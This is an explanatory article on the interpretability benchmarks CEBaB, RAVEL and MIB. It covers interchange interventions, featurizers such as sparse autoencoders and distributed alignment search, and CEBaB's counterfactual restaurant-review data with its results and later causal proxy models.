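# Benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods: CEBaB, RAVEL and MIB

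## How an intervention tests an explanation of a language model

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes with millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody wrote down what any of them means. Researchers have therefore developed methods for finding, inside the network, the concepts that people use to describe its task. A concept is any property with a human name, such as food quality in a restaurant review or the continent of a city. A typical claim is that one part of the network represents a city's continent, and that the network uses this part to answer questions about continents.

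Many methods now produce such claims, and for years their inventors compared them using improvised measures that differed from paper to paper. Three benchmarks standardize the comparison. *CEBaB* (2022) measures how well a method predicts the effect of a concept on a text classifier. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a method can change one fact about an entity and leave its other facts alone. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), measures, among other things, whether a method can find where a model stores a step of its reasoning. All three rely on counterfactuals, which are inputs or outputs as they would be if one concept had a different value and everything else stayed the same. In RAVEL and MIB, the researcher overwrites some of the network's internal numbers and checks whether the output changes as the explanation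 predicts.

### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors contains 4,096 numbers. The vector that a model computes at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

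In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, a layer adds to the activation it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the rule as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

activation after the layer = activation before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the activation at a single position. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, which is a convenient place to intervene because every layer's contribution passes through it. In the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", Huang and colleagues changed the residual stream at the last token of the city's name, where the model probably gathers what it has learned about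 the city.

The benchmark papers use "neuron" to mean a single dimension of an activation, which is one of those 4,096 numbers. Some writers use the word only for the units inside an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each number there separately and gives each axis its own computational role. No operation in the residual stream singles out the axes in this way, so a model can represent a concept there along any direction, including one with a little weight on thousands of neurons.

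Individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than an activation has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If concepts use those directions, each neuron must help represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as an unproven hypothesis, and they cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the concepts did not outnumber the neurons. They are also careful about the idea that a concept corresponds to a straight direction. It holds well in some settings, but in others researchers have found concepts with a curved or otherwise nonlinear form.

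### What a probe can and cannot show

A common way to look for a concept in a model's activations is to train a second, smaller model, called a classifier, to predict the concept from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this method. To probe for continents, a researcher would collect activations for several hundred city names, label each with its continent, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the test means that the activations contain information about the continent.

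A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on synthetic data in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when it occurred in the data as random noise. Models can therefore pick up properties incidentally. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no causal role.

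One remedy is to delete the information and see what breaks. In amnesic probing the researcher takes the direction *w* that the probe has learned and subtracts from the activation *h* its component along that direction:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model performs worse after the deletion, this suggests that the deleted information mattered. Unchanged performance is harder to interpret because the model may store another copy of the information elsewhere. Deletion is also rarely exact, as it can leave traces of the concept behind or damage other concepts that overlap with it. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for causal experiments to test. Deletion also tests only a vague prediction, that the model will do worse. Changing the concept to another value tests a more precise one, because researchers must use the explanation to predict the model's new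 answer.

### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention makes such a change by borrowing values from a second input. The input under test is the base, and the input that supplies the new values is the source (Mueller and colleagues call it the counterfactual input). With an example from RAVEL, the procedure runs:

1. Run the model on the source, "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation at a chosen layer, at the token for Tokyo.
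2. Run the model on the base, "Paris is in the continent of", as far as the same layer.
3. Overwrite the chosen part of the activation at the token for Paris with the values recorded for Tokyo.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and read the output.

If the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", this is evidence that the chosen part carries the continent. The researcher then repeats the swap on the base "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the chosen part also carries the language, and the method has failed to separate the two.

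This operation is often called activation patching, although that term also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. Huang and colleagues prefer borrowed values because most conceivable interventions put the model into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour in such a state is little evidence of how it ordinarily works. Borrowing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a mixture of Paris and Tokyo may also be a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up this difficulty.

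The theory of causal abstraction makes precise the loose hypothesis that some part of the network "carries the continent". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Abstraction* that it is often easy to write a simple algorithm for a task in terms people understand, but hard to tell when that algorithm faithfully describes the network. They require the algorithm and the network to respond alike to matching interventions. A hypothesis therefore consists of an algorithm with named quantities, called causal variables, and an alignment that assigns each variable to some part of the network.

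In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesised algorithm first computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). The algorithm normally gives 6 for the base, but if its intermediate sum is replaced with the one from the source, it gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, at the place that supposedly holds *x* + *y*, and checks whether the network also gives 12.

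A single success of this kind proves little, because a different algorithm can predict the same output. One that adds *y* and *z* first would predict 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, that algorithm predicts 13, while the original still predicts 12. Mueller and colleagues warn that a careless choice of input pairs in real data can also leave out the cases that distinguish one hypothesis from another. They also fix the pairs in advance, so that every method is tested on the same ones.

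One hypothesis in MIB concerns the carried digit in addition. The base is 17 + 25, which carries a one from the units column, and the source is 30 + 47, which carries nothing. An algorithm that adds the base numbers but takes its carry from the source returns 32 instead of 42. Because 32 is wrong for both sums, a model's output of 32 is hard to explain except by a change in the carry.

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. Mueller and colleagues first discard pairs that the model gets wrong without any intervention. A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong, or that the researcher looked in the wrong layer or swapped the wrong part of the right activation. Researchers disagree about what a high score establishes.

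### Featurizers, and an example in two dimensions

Swapping the whole activation would move everything it encodes about Tokyo into the run on Paris, and swapping individual neurons would affect other concepts too, because each neuron takes part in many. Researchers therefore use a featurizer, a function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, called features, and can map it back. They apply the featurizer to both activations, copy the chosen features from source to base, and convert the result back into neuron values so that the model can continue its computation. The simplest featurizer is a rotation, which loses no information.

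Suppose activations had only two neurons, and the model represented country along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and continent along (−0.8, 0.6). The two directions are at right angles and have length one, so an activation's coordinate along each is its dot product with that direction. The base activation, for Paris, is (0.4, 2.2). Its country coordinate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2, and its continent coordinate is −0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1. The source activation, for Tokyo, is (−3.0, 1.0), which has a country coordinate of −1 and a continent coordinate of 3. In this toy model, a country coordinate of 2 means France and −1 means Japan, while a continent coordinate of 1 means Europe and 3 means Asia.

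To change the country alone, keep the continent coordinate at 1 and set the country coordinate to −1. Mapping back gives −1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−1.4, −0.2). From this activation the model should answer "Japan" to a question about the country and "Europe" to one about the continent. As geography that is absurd, but it is the result that shows the two concepts to be separable. Swaps of neurons do not achieve it:

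| Part taken from Tokyo | Resulting activation | Country coordinate | Continent coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | 1 |
| Country feature | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | 1 |
| First neuron | (−3.0, 2.2) | −0.04 | 3.72 |
| Second neuron | (0.4, 1.0) | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Both neurons | (−3.0, 1.0) | −1 | 3 |

Swapping the first neuron disturbs both concepts and leaves the country at a value that matches neither city. Partial swaps also fail. The target activation has −0.2 in the second neuron, but Paris and Tokyo both have at least 1.0 there, so no blend of the two can reach it.

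Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, make the same point with a tiny network that computes "and", returning true only when both inputs are true. The network rotates the inputs, coded as 0 for false and 1 for true, by 20 degrees to get the values of its two neurons. It then adds those values and subtracts 1.8, and a positive total means true. Suppose the base inputs are false and true, and the source inputs are both true. Replacing the first base input with the first source input should change the answer to true. But copying the first neuron's value from the source to the base gives a total of about −0.26, so the answer stays false and the hypothesis seems to fail. If the researcher instead rotates the neuron values back by 20 degrees and swaps the first resulting coordinate, the network and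 the algorithm agree on every pair, so the apparent failure came from the choice of coordinates, not the network.

### Three methods and their training objectives

In a real model, nobody knows the right directions beforehand. The benchmarks compare several methods of finding them, and most of the disagreement over the results concerns three of these methods.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a list of features *f*, and a decoder turns *f* back into an approximation *ĥ*:

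f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the features' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Counting the active features would measure sparsity better, but the count does not change smoothly, so gradient descent (training by many small corrections) cannot use it. The SAE could also reduce the sum without becoming sparser, by shrinking every feature and enlarging the decoder to compensate. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder's directions at one. Some newer SAEs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the *k* largest features. The dictionary normally has many more features than the activation has dimensions; Huang and colleagues trained one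 with 16,384 features for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama2-7B.

This loss has no term for concepts or for the model's answers. SAEs are trained in the hope that sparse features will match concepts anyway. In the two-dimensional example, an SAE might well learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). But its feature values cannot be negative, so it could not represent Japan's −1 along that direction and would need another feature pointing the opposite way. Even in the best case, then, one concept can take up several SAE features.

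An SAE is also an imperfect featurizer, since encoding and decoding lose part of the activation, the reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues caution that the larger this error, the less faithful the method is to the model. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues add the base input's error back after each swap. The new activation is then

h_new = h_base + W_dec (f_new − f_base)

so that an intervention that swaps no features leaves the model untouched. The repair has a price. Whatever the SAE failed to capture stays as it was for Paris, and if part of the country information lies there, no choice of SAE features can move it.

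The learned binary mask, or DBM (from "differential binary masking"), creates no features. It takes an existing set, whether neurons or SAE features, and learns which of them to swap. Each feature has a gate *g* between 0 and 1, which training adjusts through a number *m*:

g = σ(m / T), f_new = (1 − g) f_base + g f_source

loss = CE(output of the model after the swap, y)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature *T* falls during training, which pushes each gate towards fully open or fully shut. CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the model gives a high probability to the counterfactual label *y*, the answer it should give if the hypothesis is right. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) assign these labels according to which features the mask is meant to select. For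 country features, a question about the country takes its label from the source (Japan), and a question about the continent keeps the label of the base (Europe). For continent features, the labels are the other way round. Huang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the number of open gates small.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the same kind of label to learn the directions themselves. It starts from *k* random directions at right angles to each other, which form the columns of a matrix *Q*. For each pair of inputs it swaps the coordinates along those directions,

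h_new = h_base + Q (Qᵀh_source − Qᵀh_base)

and then adjusts *Q* to reduce the same cross-entropy loss. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. In the two-dimensional example *Q* is a single direction, and training amounts to turning it until the answers come out as "Japan" and "Europe", which happens at about 53 degrees from the axis of the first neuron. The researcher has to choose *k* beforehand. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced, learns the number of directions as well, by means of a mask over the rotated coordinates.

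In its first experiments, DAS found a much more accurate alignment than a search over neurons did. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, DAS found directions for the two results with an interchange intervention accuracy of up to 100%. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and the neuron alignment closest to the DAS solution reached 73%. These accuracies were measured on the pairs used in training, so they show what DAS can fit but not how well the directions generalize to new cases.

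### Building features and choosing among them

The mask and DAS train on the same labels with almost the same loss. DAS uses the labels to learn the features themselves, while the mask uses them only to select which existing features to swap.

| Method | What determines the features | What assigns them to a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Mask over neurons | The model's own dimensions | Counterfactual labels |
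| Mask over principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | Counterfactual labels |
| Mask over SAE features | Reconstruction and sparsity | Counterfactual labels |
| DAS | Counterfactual labels | The same labels, in the same step |

SAEs learn their features without labels, but testing one on countries requires labels, because somebody has to decide which of its thousands of unnamed features stand for the country. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the SAE features and kept the features to which it gave the most weight. Their results list the SAE's supervision as "None", which describes how its features were learned but not how they were selected. The classifier is also a probe, so it favours features that predict the country whether or not the model uses them. Chaudhary and Geiger, and later Mueller and colleagues,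 replaced the classifier with a mask trained on counterfactual outputs, so that the choice of SAE features also rests on causal evidence.

Under that arrangement, an SAE and DAS can use the same labelled pairs. The remaining difference is that the SAE's mask can only keep or drop entries in a fixed dictionary, while DAS can place its directions anywhere in the activation. Chaudhary and Geiger therefore treat DAS as a "skyline" that shows what is attainable, rather than as an equal competitor. They also note that an SAE whose features spanned the same subspaces could do equally well. DAS is less general because its directions serve only the variable that supplied the labels. A new variable requires new counterfactual pairs and new training, whereas an SAE offers the same dictionary for every concept.

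## CEBaB: predicting the effect of a concept on a classifier

CEBaB (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), the oldest of the three benchmarks, provides data for testing whether a method that explains a classifier can predict how changing one concept in a text would affect the classifier's output. The classifiers read restaurant reviews and predict their star ratings. For a review that praises the food and complains about the waiter, for example, the method should predict how the output would change if the food had been bad and everything else had stayed the same. It can do this without finding anything inside the model.

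A diner reviews only the meal that took place, so ordinary reviews don't show what the same diner would have written about the same evening with worse food. Comparing all the reviews that praise the food with all those that criticise it doesn't isolate the effect of the food, since restaurants with bad food may also have bad service. Abraham and colleagues therefore paid people to write the reviews that diners would have written if the food had been different.

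### Reviews rewritten one aspect at a time

The dataset starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 American restaurants, posted in 2010 on the booking website OpenTable. In January and February 2022, Abraham and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rewrite these reviews at 25 cents per edit. For each edit, a worker received one review and one goal, such as making the review negative about the food, and had to leave everything else unchanged. Each goal set one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the review expresses no view of that aspect. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts.

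In a toy example from the paper, the original review reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and has four stars. When the food label is changed to negative, the lobster becomes terrible and the rating falls to two stars. When the food label is changed to unknown, the review no longer mentions the lobster and has three stars. Any two versions of a review that differ in the label of a single aspect form an edit pair, so the two edited versions also form a pair with each other.

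Five workers labelled every aspect of each text, and five gave the text an overall rating from one to five stars. A label or rating counts if at least three of the five agree on it. By this standard, 99% of the edits achieved their goal, and 88% of the texts have a majority star rating.

An edit can have the correct label and still change other parts of the review. In one pair from the dataset, the text with negative ambiance reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the text with unknown ambiance reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The labels differ only in ambiance, but the rating rises from one star to five because the worker reversed the diner's whole opinion. Edits also vary between workers. The dataset contains two independent edits for 176 combinations of review and goal, and the ratings in most of these pairs differ by no more than one star. Abraham and colleagues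 conclude that the noise exists but has no major effect on the ratings.

The inclusive training set has 11,728 texts and keeps originals together with their edits. The exclusive training set has 1,755 texts, only one from each family of related versions. A classifier or explanation method trained on both versions of a review could learn the effect of an edit directly, which would make the test too easy and unlike most real situations, where no edited versions exist. Abraham and colleagues compared explanation methods using only classifiers trained on the exclusive set. The test reviews come from families that do not appear in training.

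### Measuring an effect, and the error in predicting it

The quantity to predict is the individual causal concept effect. In the idealised definition, a dining experience *u* gives rise to a review *x*, in which the concept *C* has the value *c*. The effect of changing that value to *c′* is

effect = E[ N(review) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − N(x)

where N is the classifier's output, a list with one probability for each possible rating. The notation "do" means that someone sets the concept to its new value while the experience *u* stays fixed. The E stands for an average, because the same experience could lead a diner to write many different reviews. Nobody can compute this average for real text. As Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, point out, that would require complete knowledge of the process that produced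 the review. CEBaB replaces the average with a single human edit:

measured effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

This effect belongs to the classifier and can differ from the effect on human readers. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer from Google, which means that they trained the existing model further to predict the stars. The average changes, in stars, are:

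| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Human ratings | BERT's predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as people do, but service and ambiance affect it more strongly. A good explanation of BERT should reproduce the right-hand column, including these larger effects.

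These averages concern reviews in general. The score that Abraham and colleagues use compares predictions with the measured effect one review at a time, because they consider the most practical question to be why a model gave a particular output for an actual input. An explanation method's error is the distance between its predicted effect and the measured one, averaged over the edit pairs. They report three distances, for which Gat and colleagues give explicit formulas. With *y* for the measured effect and *ŷ* for the prediction,

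cosine distance = 1 − (y·ŷ) / (‖y‖ ‖ŷ‖)

L2 distance = ‖y − ŷ‖

norm difference = | ‖y‖ − ‖ŷ‖ |

Cosine distance depends only on the direction of the predicted change, meaning which ratings gain or lose probability and in what proportion. Norm difference depends only on the change's size. L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, depends on both.

An invented example with three ratings (bad, average and good) shows how the metrics can disagree. After an edit that makes the food bad, a classifier's output moves from (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The measured effect is the difference, (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), which has length √(0.25 + 0.01 + 0.36) ≈ 0.79. A method that predicts half of this change gets the direction right but the size wrong. The table compares it with a method that gets the size right but reverses the direction, and with one that predicts no change.

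| Prediction | Predicted effect | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the change | (0.25, 0.05, −0.3) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| The change reversed | (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6) | 2 | 1.57 | 0 |
| No change | (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Norm difference can give a perfect score to a prediction that is wrong about every rating. L2 distance can favor methods that predict small effects. If a method predicts almost no effect, its error is never much larger than the true effect, whereas a large prediction in the wrong direction can have twice that error. A method can therefore get a respectable L2 score without any information about the classifier. Cosine distance is the relevant measure for finding out whether a classifier reacts to a concept in the wrong direction, but the size of the effect also matters for finding out whether it reacts too strongly.

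### The baseline and the six methods

Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a baseline they call Approx, for "approximate counterfactual". Approx replaces the edited review with a different real review whose four aspect labels match those the edited review should have. Gat and colleagues give an example in which the goal is to make the service in the lobster review positive. The human edit makes the waiter friendly. A matching review might be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service", which has the right labels but describes another meal. The predicted effect is the classifier's output on the matching review minus its output on the original. In the experiments, a separate classifier supplies the aspect labels, so the baseline does not need human labels at test time.

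CONEXP ("conditional expectation") takes the classifier's average output over all reviews in which the aspect has the new value and subtracts the average over those in which it has the old value, so it predicts the same effect for every review. It also mixes the effect of the concept with the effects of anything that tends to occur with it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) introduced CONEXP as a non-causal baseline in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* and demonstrated this fault on pictures of single bars. They trained a classifier to tell horizontal from vertical bars, using data in which 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Recolouring the bars had no effect on the classifier, so the true effect of colour was 0.00, but CONEXP gave 0.21.

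S-Learner reduces this problem by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from all four aspect labels. To estimate the effect of bad food, it compares the regression's output for the review's own labels with its output when only the food label is changed. It takes the other three aspects into account, but it treats reviews with the same labels as identical.

The other four methods use the classifier's internal activations or alter the underlying language model:

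- **TCAV** (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) trains a linear classifier to separate activations of reviews that mention a concept from those of reviews that do not. This gives a direction in activation space. The method then computes how fast the classifier's logit for each rating (its raw score, before conversion to a probability) changes as the activation moves a tiny distance that way. TCAV originally reported the share of inputs for which that change was positive. Abraham and colleagues used the rates of change themselves, squashed into the range from −1 to 1 because the measured effects are differences between probabilities.
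- **ConceptSHAP** uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. To credit food, it takes each of the eight possible combinations of the other three aspects, measures how the output changes when food joins the combination, and forms a weighted average. For each combination, a small auxiliary network tries to rebuild what the classifier needs from the activation's coordinates along the chosen concept directions.
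- **INLP** (Iterative Nullspace Projection) repeats the deletion used in amnesic probing, each time with a new linear probe trained on what is left. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds, although the probes were already guessing at random after four or five. The predicted effect is the output after the deletion minus the output before it.
- **CausaLM** trains a second version of the language model whose representations carry as little information as possible about the concept, while keeping information about the aspect most correlated with it. A classifier trained on these representations gives the output to compare with the original.

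The methods differ widely in what they receive when they make a prediction:

| Method | Information about the concepts at test time | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Approx | Predicted labels of all four aspects, and the new value | Outputs only |
| S-Learner | Predicted labels of all four aspects, and the new value | Outputs only |
| CONEXP | The old and the new value of one aspect | Outputs only |
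| TCAV | None | Weights |
| ConceptSHAP | None | Weights |
| INLP | None | Weights |
| CausaLM | None | Control over its training |

"None" here means that the method is told which aspect will change but not its new value. All four of these methods still use concept labels in training, to find their directions or to remove the concept.

### Results for BERT

The errors below are for BERT predicting one of five ratings, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better. The random row shows the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

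| Method | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.61 | 0.81 | **0.44** |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | **0.74** | 0.54 |
| INLP | **0.59** | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the baseline did best overall. It had the lowest norm difference by a clear margin and effectively tied with INLP on cosine distance, where the gap of 0.02 is smaller than the variation between INLP's training runs. S-Learner was clearly the best on L2 distance. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than chance at predicting the direction of the change.

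The L2 column needs careful reading for the reason given above. TCAV has an L2 distance of 0.82, a norm difference of 0.78 and a cosine distance at chance. A method would get these scores if its predictions were very small and pointed in unrelated directions. Yet TCAV's L2 distance is almost the same as the baseline's, which suggests that the baseline loses much of its advantage from predicting the right direction on this measure.

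The baseline's error comes partly from relying on a single review, which has its own length, style and content. Gat and colleagues tested this by averaging the predictions from ten matching reviews. For BERT, the L2 distance fell from 0.81 to 0.68 and the cosine distance from 0.58 to 0.48, while the norm difference barely changed. All three figures are lower than S-Learner's in the original experiment, but the comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different training data and candidate reviews.

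Gat and colleagues also measured how much matching contributes, averaging the error over five classifiers and all three distances. Choosing a random review with the new value of the changed aspect gave an error of 0.66. Requiring the other aspects to match as well reduced it to 0.58, while averaging ten random choices without that requirement reduced it to 0.54. Averaging out the noise of a single review therefore helped more than matching the other three aspects. Both gains are small compared with the gain from writing a proper counterfactual. When ChatGPT edited the original review, without any examples to follow, the error was 0.32.

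The ranking also changes with the classifier and the number of ratings. Besides BERT, Abraham and colleagues tested RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT), GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network, on versions of the task with two, three and five ratings. The baseline had the lowest norm difference, or tied for it, in nearly every case. On cosine distance, S-Learner did best slightly more often. INLP's good cosine score held for RoBERTa but not for GPT-2, where it scored 1.00, no better than chance. For BERT, the baseline had a lower L2 distance than S-Learner with two ratings (0.19 versus 0.31) but a higher one with five.

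### How far the methods competed on equal terms

The inputs listed in the table explain much of the ranking. Approx and S-Learner receive both the other aspects of the review and the new value of the changed aspect. CONEXP receives only the change in one aspect, and it ranked behind them on cosine distance and norm difference. The remaining methods must predict an effect without being given the change that causes it. For instance, when a review criticizes the food, changing the criticism to praise raises BERT's rating by 1.90 stars on average and deleting the mention of food raises it by 1.00, but TCAV gives the same prediction for both changes.

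TCAV is also at a disadvantage here because its direction separates reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that do not, whether the mention is praise or complaint. Moving along that direction makes a review more "about food", which could raise or lower the rating. TCAV's chance-level score may therefore result more from how the method was adapted to CEBaB than from its use of directions in activation space.

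INLP and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, which corresponds to changing its label to unknown. If each edit pair is counted once in each direction, about 30% of the changes are removals. Another 30% introduce an aspect that the review did not mention, and the rest turn praise into complaint or the reverse. This limitation may explain why INLP has one of the best cosine distances but a norm difference worse than random. When a review complains about the food, deleting the complaint and replacing it with praise usually move the rating in the same direction, but by different amounts. A method that always predicts the effect of a deletion could therefore often get the direction right but the size wrong.

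Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP might overtake the baseline if someone extended it to use the information it lacks. They also think INLP and the baseline may benefit from using the original classifier, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. The experiment can't separate that explanation from the others, because the methods differ in several respects at once. The fairest comparison is between the baseline and S-Learner, which receive the same labels and access to the classifier, and its result depends on the distance metric.

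None of the six methods used the edited reviews in the inclusive training set, so their poor results apply to methods that must infer the effect of a change without having seen examples of it. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, published later in 2022, describes explainers that train on such examples.

The scores also depend on how good the human edits are. An explanation method could predict the average effect of bad food perfectly and still have a positive error, because the measured effect includes one worker's choice of words. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *LIBERTy*, and also object that the benchmark is narrow, with four concepts and one kind of short text.

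### An effect on the output is not a location in the model

CEBaB measures how a change in the review affects the classifier's output, but it doesn't test how the classifier computes that output. Geiger and colleagues make this explicit in *Causal Abstraction*, where they describe the dining experience, the review and the network as one large causal model. To study the effect of food, they remove all the other variables, including the network's activations, and keep only food quality as the cause and the output rating as its effect.

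This is why the baseline can win. It runs the classifier on two reviews and subtracts the results, so it would give the same answer for any two networks with identical outputs, even if they worked differently inside. That is fine for finding out whether a hiring model reacts to an applicant's gender, but it provides no evidence about whether a particular direction in a particular layer encodes food quality.

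INLP and TCAV use such directions, but CEBaB scores only the output they predict. A low error is indirect evidence that the direction matters, but a high error does not show that the method identified the wrong part of the activation. A method that deletes exactly the part that carries food quality could still score badly, because the human edit replaced the bad food with good food instead of deleting it. Interchange interventions avoid this mismatch because they also replace one value with another.

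Abraham and colleagues did not test any SAEs, and DAS did not appear until 2023, so the 2022 CEBaB scores provide no evidence about whether SAEs or DAS is better.

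## After CEBaB: explainers trained on counterfactuals, and the LIBERTy datasets

In the original CEBaB comparison, every method had to predict the effect of an edit without having seen any edited reviews. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained explainers on the edited reviews and reduced the errors for BERT by about 40%. Later work achieved similar gains with edits written by a language model. That approach did badly on a different test, the LIBERTy datasets of January 2026.

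### A second network that imitates the first

A causal proxy model is a second network, P, that learns to behave like the classifier N that it is meant to explain. It starts as a copy of N, with the same weights. Training then teaches it to give N's output for an ordinary review *x*, and to predict from *x* alone what N would output for the edited review *x′*. The loss for ordinary reviews is

mimic loss = CE(N(x), P(x))

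where CE is again the cross-entropy. For the edited reviews, P needs to know which concept changes and to what value. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of supplying this information.

The input version adds a new token to the review for each possible change, such as "service becomes positive":

input loss = CE(N(x′), P(x + token))

The hidden-state version uses an interchange intervention. In BERT, each of the four aspects gets its own slice of 192 numbers in one activation at layer 10. To predict the effect of good service, the researcher runs the proxy on any other review *s* that praises the service and copies its service slice into the proxy's run on *x*:

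hidden-state loss = CE(N(x′), P(x, with the slice from s))

The slice is the proxy's only information about the change, so training pushes the proxy to encode everything relevant about service there. Neither version needs an edited review at test time. The predicted effect is the proxy's counterfactual output minus N(x).

CEBaB's human edits gave 19,684 training pairs. Another 74,574 "sampled" pairs came from matching original reviews with one another by their aspect labels, as the Approx baseline does. Sampled pairs take much less work to produce but are less exact.

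### Scores with human-written and sampled pairs

Wu and colleagues compared the proxies with an S-Learner that also trained on the counterfactual texts, and with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Given a few example pairs, GPT-3 wrote an edited review, which the classifier then rated. The "earlier best" row below gives the lowest error on each measure from any method in the original comparison. All figures are for BERT with five ratings, and lower is better.

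| Training pairs | Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier best | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Sampled | S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Sampled | GPT-3 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Sampled | Input proxy | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Sampled | Hidden-state proxy | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Human-written | S-Learner | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Human-written | GPT-3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
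| Human-written | Input proxy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Human-written | Hidden-state proxy | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The quality of the pairs mattered more than the choice between the two proxies. With human-written examples, GPT-3 did about as well as either proxy on BERT and beat both on all three measures on the LSTM. Sampled examples hurt GPT-3 more than they hurt the proxies, presumably because they led it to write a new review instead of editing the old one. The proxies trained on sampled pairs still beat the earlier best result in every case except RoBERTa's norm difference, where the hidden-state proxy tied it at 0.45.

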